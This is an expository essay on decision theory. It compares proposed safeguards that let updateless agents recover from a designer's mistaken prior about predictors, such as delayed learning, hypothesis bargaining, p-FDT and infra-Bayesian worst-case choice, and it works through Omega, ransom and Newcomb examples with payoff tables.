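In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski states two conditions that would make an updateless agent learn. One is Learning-UDT (UDT is short for updateless decision theory). Let *P*₀ be the agent's prior and *P*ₙ the beliefs it would hold after updating on its first *n* observations. The agent satisfies Learning-UDT if, for every *n*, there is a time after which it always decides as an updateless agent with prior *P*ₙ would. This includes *n* = 0, so an agent can satisfy the condition only if its original prior and each updated version eventually lead to the same decisions.

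Learning-UDT therefore restricts which priors a designer may install. It excludes a prior under which Omega returns every week because of the same coin toss, since paying forever is best according to the original prior and refusing is best according to the updated one. The imaginary Bayesian in Demski's essay objects that reality may contain such situations, and that a designer who rules them out is asking her agent to be deluded. Demski concedes that such situations are possible. He compares the restriction to the assumption that an environment has no deadly traps, which is false of the real world but may be necessary for studying how agents learn by exploring. He leaves open whether anyone can construct a rich prior that meets the condition.

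Eventual Learning changes the agent instead of the prior. At time *t*, the agent acts as an updateless agent whose prior is its beliefs after *f*(*t*) observations, where *f*(*t*) never decreases and grows without limit. If *f*(*t*) = *t*, the agent is an ordinary updateful agent. If *f* grows more slowly, the agent still takes every observation into account, but after a delay.

Suppose the delay is 50 weeks, and Omega asks for $100 a week because of one coin that landed tails. For the first 50 weeks, the agent's working prior still gives heads its original probability, so the agent pays. From week 51, the working prior includes the result of the toss and gives heads a probability of zero. The agent then expects no benefit from paying, so it refuses.

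If the designer assumed a fair coin when the right probability of heads was 1 in 1,000, her mistake now costs $89.90 a week for 50 weeks, or $4,495 in total, instead of $89.90 a week indefinitely. If she was right that the coin was fair, the agent gives up an average of $4,950 a week from week 51. As Demski wants, the agent will still pay when Omega tosses a new coin each week, because its working prior doesn't yet include that week's toss.

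The delay is a weakness in an agent that refuses ransom. An extortionist who can hold a threat open for a year only has to wait until the attack enters the agent's working prior. From then on, the agent takes the attack as given and sees no deterrent value in refusing, so it pays. Predictors will foresee this and attack, so the delay must be longer than any opponent can wait.

Late learning also helps against anti-predictors, since the agent will eventually count the ones it has met, but only if the designer gave them a nonzero probability.

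The Bayesian also objects that an agent which expects to update has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. In week 1, the agent in the example can foresee that it will stop paying. By its current prior, stopping looks like a bad mistake, so it would like to bind itself to continue. Demski answered in 2024 that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) weakens that answer, because it sketches proofs that several kinds of updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged under certain conditions. A designer who wants her agent to update later therefore has to prevent it from binding itself before then.

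### Learning which prior the designers endorse

Sometimes the designers' beliefs are sound but nobody has managed to write them down. Demski gives an example with two candidate human priors, one of them disastrous. He proposes having the AI find out which candidate is right and then switch to it completely.

One commenter didn't see why this required anything beyond ordinary updateless choice. In the commenter's example, one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation shows which one has the $100. An updateless AI will do the calculation and open that envelope if it has time, and otherwise open neither. Demski replied that this works only if each hypothesis is just about the world where it is true. As with the puppies and rainbows, the problem arises when one candidate prior attaches rewards to what the AI does even in worlds where the other candidate is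 right.

Lizard World shows how that could happen. Suppose candidate A gives no chance to lizards, while candidate B gives a 50% chance to lizards who reward the AI for refusing Omega on Earth, regardless of what it has learned about its designers. An equal mixture of the two gives the lizards a 25% chance. Any reward above $14,850 then makes the AI refuse a bet worth $4,950, even after it has established that its designers hold A. An AI that switches completely to A ignores the lizards and pays Omega.

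This design corrects a typing error or a badly chosen candidate, but not a false belief the designers really hold. If they are convinced that 99% of extortionists are perfect predictors, an AI that learns their prior will refuse to pay ransom with the same confidence. It will also share their ignorance of anti-predictors. Demski would rather have the AI learn the beliefs people endorse than the ones they happen to have, which could catch mistakes they would recognise on reflection. But it also gives an extortionist a reason to try to influence the designers, or the AI's evidence about them.

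### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski credits the researchers Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor with suggesting that the possibilities in a prior should bargain over the agent's policy. Under Nash bargaining, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. The result may look like expected utility maximisation with some prior, but that prior need not give equal weight to both sides of a fair coin.

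In his illustration, Omega visits the agent five times about the same coin, and the agent starts with $500. Without a deal, the agent would end up with nothing in either branch. The table gives the agent's final wealth in each branch.

| Times the agent agrees | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
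| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Agreeing twice gives the largest product. An ordinary updateless agent that values every dollar equally would agree all five times.

The product doesn't contain the probability of heads, so a designer's error about that probability can't change the result. Scoring the policies in expected dollars shows what this protection costs:

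| True chance of heads | Agree five times | Agree twice | Never agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $24,750 | $9,900 | $0 |
| 1/1,000 | −$449.50 | −$179.80 | $0 |

Agreeing twice isn't the best policy in either row. It removes 60% of the loss if the designer overestimated heads, but also 60% of the gain if she was right. She could restore the probabilities by raising each branch's wealth to the power of its probability before multiplying. The agent would then refuse every time if the probability of heads were below about 7%, whereas an ordinary updateless agent refuses only below 1%.

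The figures also depend on each branch having nothing without a deal. If each branch would keep its $500 without one, the tails branch could only lose by paying, and there would be no bargain. Demski acknowledges this difficulty and imagines the payments as part of some larger agreement. A commenter asked why it mattered that Omega came repeatedly, since a single request for more money should raise the same issue. Demski agreed that the bargaining idea has nothing to do with repetition.

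He also asks whether a fair bargain could give little weight to "greedy" hypotheses such as Lizard World, which would dictate much of what the agent does elsewhere. This would protect a designer who had imagined anti-predictors that don't exist. But a real demon with $100 million to give away would count as just as greedy, and the agent would give it too little weight. A demon that the designer never thought of would be left out of the bargain.

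### A causal default with vetted exceptions

Pragmatic functional decision theory, or p-FDT, comes from a July 2026 post by a decision theorist. It treats responsive predictors as exceptions that the agent has to establish. The agent decides in four steps:

1. It works out which action causal decision theory recommends, and that action's expected utility.
2. It looks for processes in the world that probably compute the same function as its own decision-making, such as a predictor's simulation of it.
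3. For each such link, it finds the policy that would do best if the link is real. It weights the result by the probability that the link is real, and assumes that otherwise the world responds as causal decision theory expects.
4. It adopts the best of these policies if that policy beats the causal action. Otherwise it takes the causal action.

In the second step, the agent uses ordinary testing instead of an abstract theory to judge whether two algorithms are the same. It can compare their code, run both on many inputs and look for one where their outputs differ. If someone claims a good record as a predictor, the agent should check it, including with randomised trials that would expose a predictor who relies only on a gene.

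Weighting a link by its probability gives the same thresholds as before. If a real link means the predictor is perfect, one-boxing for $1,000,000 is better when the link's probability is above 0.1%. For a prize of $3,000, the threshold is one third. According to the post, however, the agent would usually take both boxes against a shrewd human judge of character, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 0.1%.

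The weighting also does not prevent a costly overestimate. An agent that puts the share of responsive extortionists at 99% when the true share is 50% still refuses, and loses $400,000 more per extortionist than it would by paying. Any protection comes from the vetting, which should stop the agent from reaching 99% on hearsay.

If the agent can't vet a predictor who is in fact perfect, it falls back on the causal action. In Newcomb's problem, that costs it $999,000. In the ransom case, the causal action is to pay, which costs at most $100,000 more than refusing. A causal default is therefore a much better safeguard for an agent that will mainly face extortion than for one that will mainly face Newcomb's problem.

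The designer must also make sure the agent doesn't treat a ransom demand as evidence against the link. Otherwise the agent will pay, and predictors will attack.

The procedure, if read literally, has a different weakness with anti-predictors because it evaluates links one at a time. Suppose an agent has vetted both Newcomb's predictor and the demon from Newcomb's Revenge. Given the link to the predictor, one-boxing in Newcomb's problem beats the causal action by $999,000. Given the link to the demon, the best choice there is two-boxing, which is already the causal action, so this link offers no improvement. The agent therefore adopts one-boxing and goes on losing $1,000,000 to every demon. The designer could avoid the problem by having the agent score each policy against all its vetted links together.

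The post concedes that some predictors would defeat the procedure anyway, such as an Omega that rewards the agent for choosing its second-best option.

### Updating on calculations but not on observations

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, points out that an agent can weaken its position just by thinking. If Alice works out that the other driver in Chicken will dare, she will want to swerve. She may therefore prefer to commit to daring before she thinks about him at all, but if both drivers do this, they will crash.

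One commenter proposed that agents should always update on the results of their calculations and stay updateless about what they observe. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so it doesn't need to rush into a commitment. It pays Omega when a coin lands tails, but if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, the agent stops paying once it has calculated the digit.

This repairs mistakes in the designer's reasoning. If she had accurate figures for the ransom problem but miscalculated the break-even share, the agent can redo the calculation. If she was wrong about how many extortionists are predictors, or how many demons there are, the agent needs observations to correct the mistake, and its prior still determines how it responds to those observations.

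The cost is clearest in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can calculate what the predictor put in box B, and whatever the answer, it then does better by taking both boxes. A predictor who understands the agent therefore leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The commenter accepts that such an agent will lose some money to predictors, but doubts that bets on calculations are common and adds that the agent could sometimes bind itself beforehand.

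Soto has two doubts of his own. First, philosophers since Quine have questioned whether there is a sharp line between facts one can calculate and facts one must observe. Second, even if everyone drew the line in the same place, some agents might refuse to update on calculations because they expected to gain by refusing.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski had already described a compromise in which the agent calculates briefly, chooses a policy based on its rough early beliefs, and lets that policy determine how to use the results of longer calculations. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent chooses to one-box before it knows what is in the box. The predictor can retrace this short calculation, so she fills the box.

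The designer has to decide when the agent chooses its policy. If it chooses too late, it may already know facts it would have done better to ignore. If it chooses too early, its beliefs are still poor, and Demski says it then has to accept "crazier possibilities". He had no principled way to find the right moment and called the method a "dirty trick".

### Choosing for the worst case

A designer who has no good basis for a probability could give her agent a set of hypotheses and have it choose the policy with the best worst case across them. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of such agents. They average over ordinary uncertainty, such as the result of a fair coin toss, but take the minimum over what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where there are no grounds for assigning probabilities.

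Each hypothesis evaluates a policy by

λ · *E*(return) + *b*

where *E*(return) is the policy's expected return under that hypothesis, λ is a scale factor and *b* is a fixed amount. The agent scores the policy by the lowest of these values. When an observation rules out some branches, the agent adds their expected return to *b* instead of discarding it. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan, so like an updateless agent it can go on counting branches that it knows didn't happen.

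Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this type and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability *p* of one-boxing, and a predictor with accuracy α read this policy and forecast one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). One-boxing is best if α is above 55% and two-boxing is best if it is below, and the agent chose correctly at every accuracy.

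But the designers had given the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and Aryal and colleagues say that it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that the agent uses correct beliefs about a predictor well, but it doesn't show what would happen if those beliefs were wrong.

A separate experiment, with no predictor, tested a wrong prior. The agent repeatedly chose between two arms of a gambling machine, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other paying 1 with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also occasionally lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considered the worst case over safe and risky worlds, while ordinary Bayesian agents assigned a probability to the world being risky. The table shows the results for the Bayesian agent that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret is the expected loss compared with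 the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assuming 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assuming 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, assuming 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution prevented most of the loss that the wrong prior caused in risky worlds, but a Bayesian with the right prior did equally well there. In mostly safe worlds, caution led to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 on average, so a regret of 39.6 equals about 99 such pulls.

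The Newcomb experiment can be extended on paper to a designer who knows only that the predictor's accuracy is between 50% and 99%. Always one-boxing guarantees an average of at least $5, and always two-boxing guarantees at least $1.10. Tossing a fair coin guarantees more than either, an average of $5.50, because the predictor then forecasts one-boxing half the time at any level of accuracy.

| Predictor | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Tossing a coin |
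|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time | $9.90 | $1.10 | $5.50 |
| Guesses at random | $5.00 | $6.00 | $5.50 |
| Right 99% of the time, reversed rule | $0.10 | $10.90 | $5.50 |

The last row shows an anti-predictor who fills the box if she expects two-boxing. Tossing the coin protects the agent against her and against an overestimate of the predictor's accuracy. With the coin, the agent earns $4.40 less per game against a good ordinary predictor, and the protection fails if a predictor can foresee how the coin will land or punishes agents that toss coins.

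This protection depends on which hypotheses the designer includes. If she is sure that the predictor's accuracy is between 90% and 99%, the worst-case policy is to one-box every time. The agent then earns 10 cents if it faces an anti-predictor, which she left out. In the ransom case, if the hypotheses put the share of responsive extortionists anywhere from 50% to 99%, the agent pays, since refusing could cost $500,000 on average.

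A set can also be so permissive that the agent stops learning. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, an adversary could reset the arms' payout rates at every step, within fixed limits. The infra-Bayesian agent kept to the arm with the better guaranteed rate, and would have even if the other arm had paid more every time. Aryal and colleagues regard this as correct because an adversary could be luring the agent to the other arm. If there is no adversary, the agent can give up reward unnecessarily.

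### Whether a safeguard can do without a prior

Soto argues that no rule can settle which information an agent should act on without relying on the agent's beliefs. For example, whether Alice should base her move on the other driver's move depends on how common crazy drivers are. She can't wait until she has seen the other driver's move to decide whether to use it, because a driver who predicts how she would decide can already exploit her.

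Yudkowsky replied in the comments that a rational agent should never need to remain ignorant, since it can respond to any information in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can safely learn, but argued that its prior still determines which facts can change its actions, and that the prior may be a bad guide to this.

The designs above support him, because each has a setting that the designer must choose based on her beliefs about predictors or about what counts as evidence of them.

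| Design | What the designer must choose | If she overestimated predictors | If she overlooked anti-predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual Learning | length of the delay | losses stop after the delay | no help if their probability was zero |
| Learning the designers' prior | whose beliefs count, and after how much reflection | helps if she would recognise the mistake | helps if reflection would bring them to mind |
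| Bargaining | what each hypothesis gets without a deal | smaller losses | no help |
| p-FDT | how much evidence establishes a link | helps if the vetting is good | helps if the agent finds them and scores all links together |
| Updating on calculations | what counts as a calculation | helps only with errors of reasoning | helps only with errors of reasoning |
| Worst case | which hypotheses to include | smaller losses | helps if the set includes them |

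Soto made a similar argument in the comments on *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, where he told Demski that an agent can't get the full gain from updateless choice without the sacrifices it requires. Demski replied that an agent could accept Omega's offer a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time, and so get part of the gain without sacrificing too much in any one branch.

Soto answered that this works only because there are several cakes. An agent that faces five identical problems can be updateful in some and updateless in others, but it still has to choose between them in each one. Demski saw no conflict between the two views, and added that randomising would let an agent divide even a single cake.

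Demski's and Soto's claims seem compatible. The bargaining agent that pays Omega two times out of five gets the partial gain Demski describes. Soto's claim also holds, because paying all five times has a higher expected return if the coin is fair, and never paying has a higher one if heads is very rare. A hedge like this makes sense for a designer who can't tell which case she is in, but how far to hedge depends on how likely she thinks each case is.

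Soto and Demski disagree more about what to work on next. Soto thinks researchers should study the particular priors people have and the environment AI systems will face, for instance by finding out which ways of learning from humans are safe. Demski wants general results about which designs people should build. He expects that results proved under simplifying assumptions will often still hold when researchers relax those assumptions, just as Newton's theory of gravity still gives nearly the right answers in most cases. For mistakes about predictors, Soto's approach has an advantage when the missing quantity can be measured. An insurer with records of ransom attacks could estimate how often gangs avoid firms that are known to refuse, and that figure would help a designer whichever safeguard she chose.
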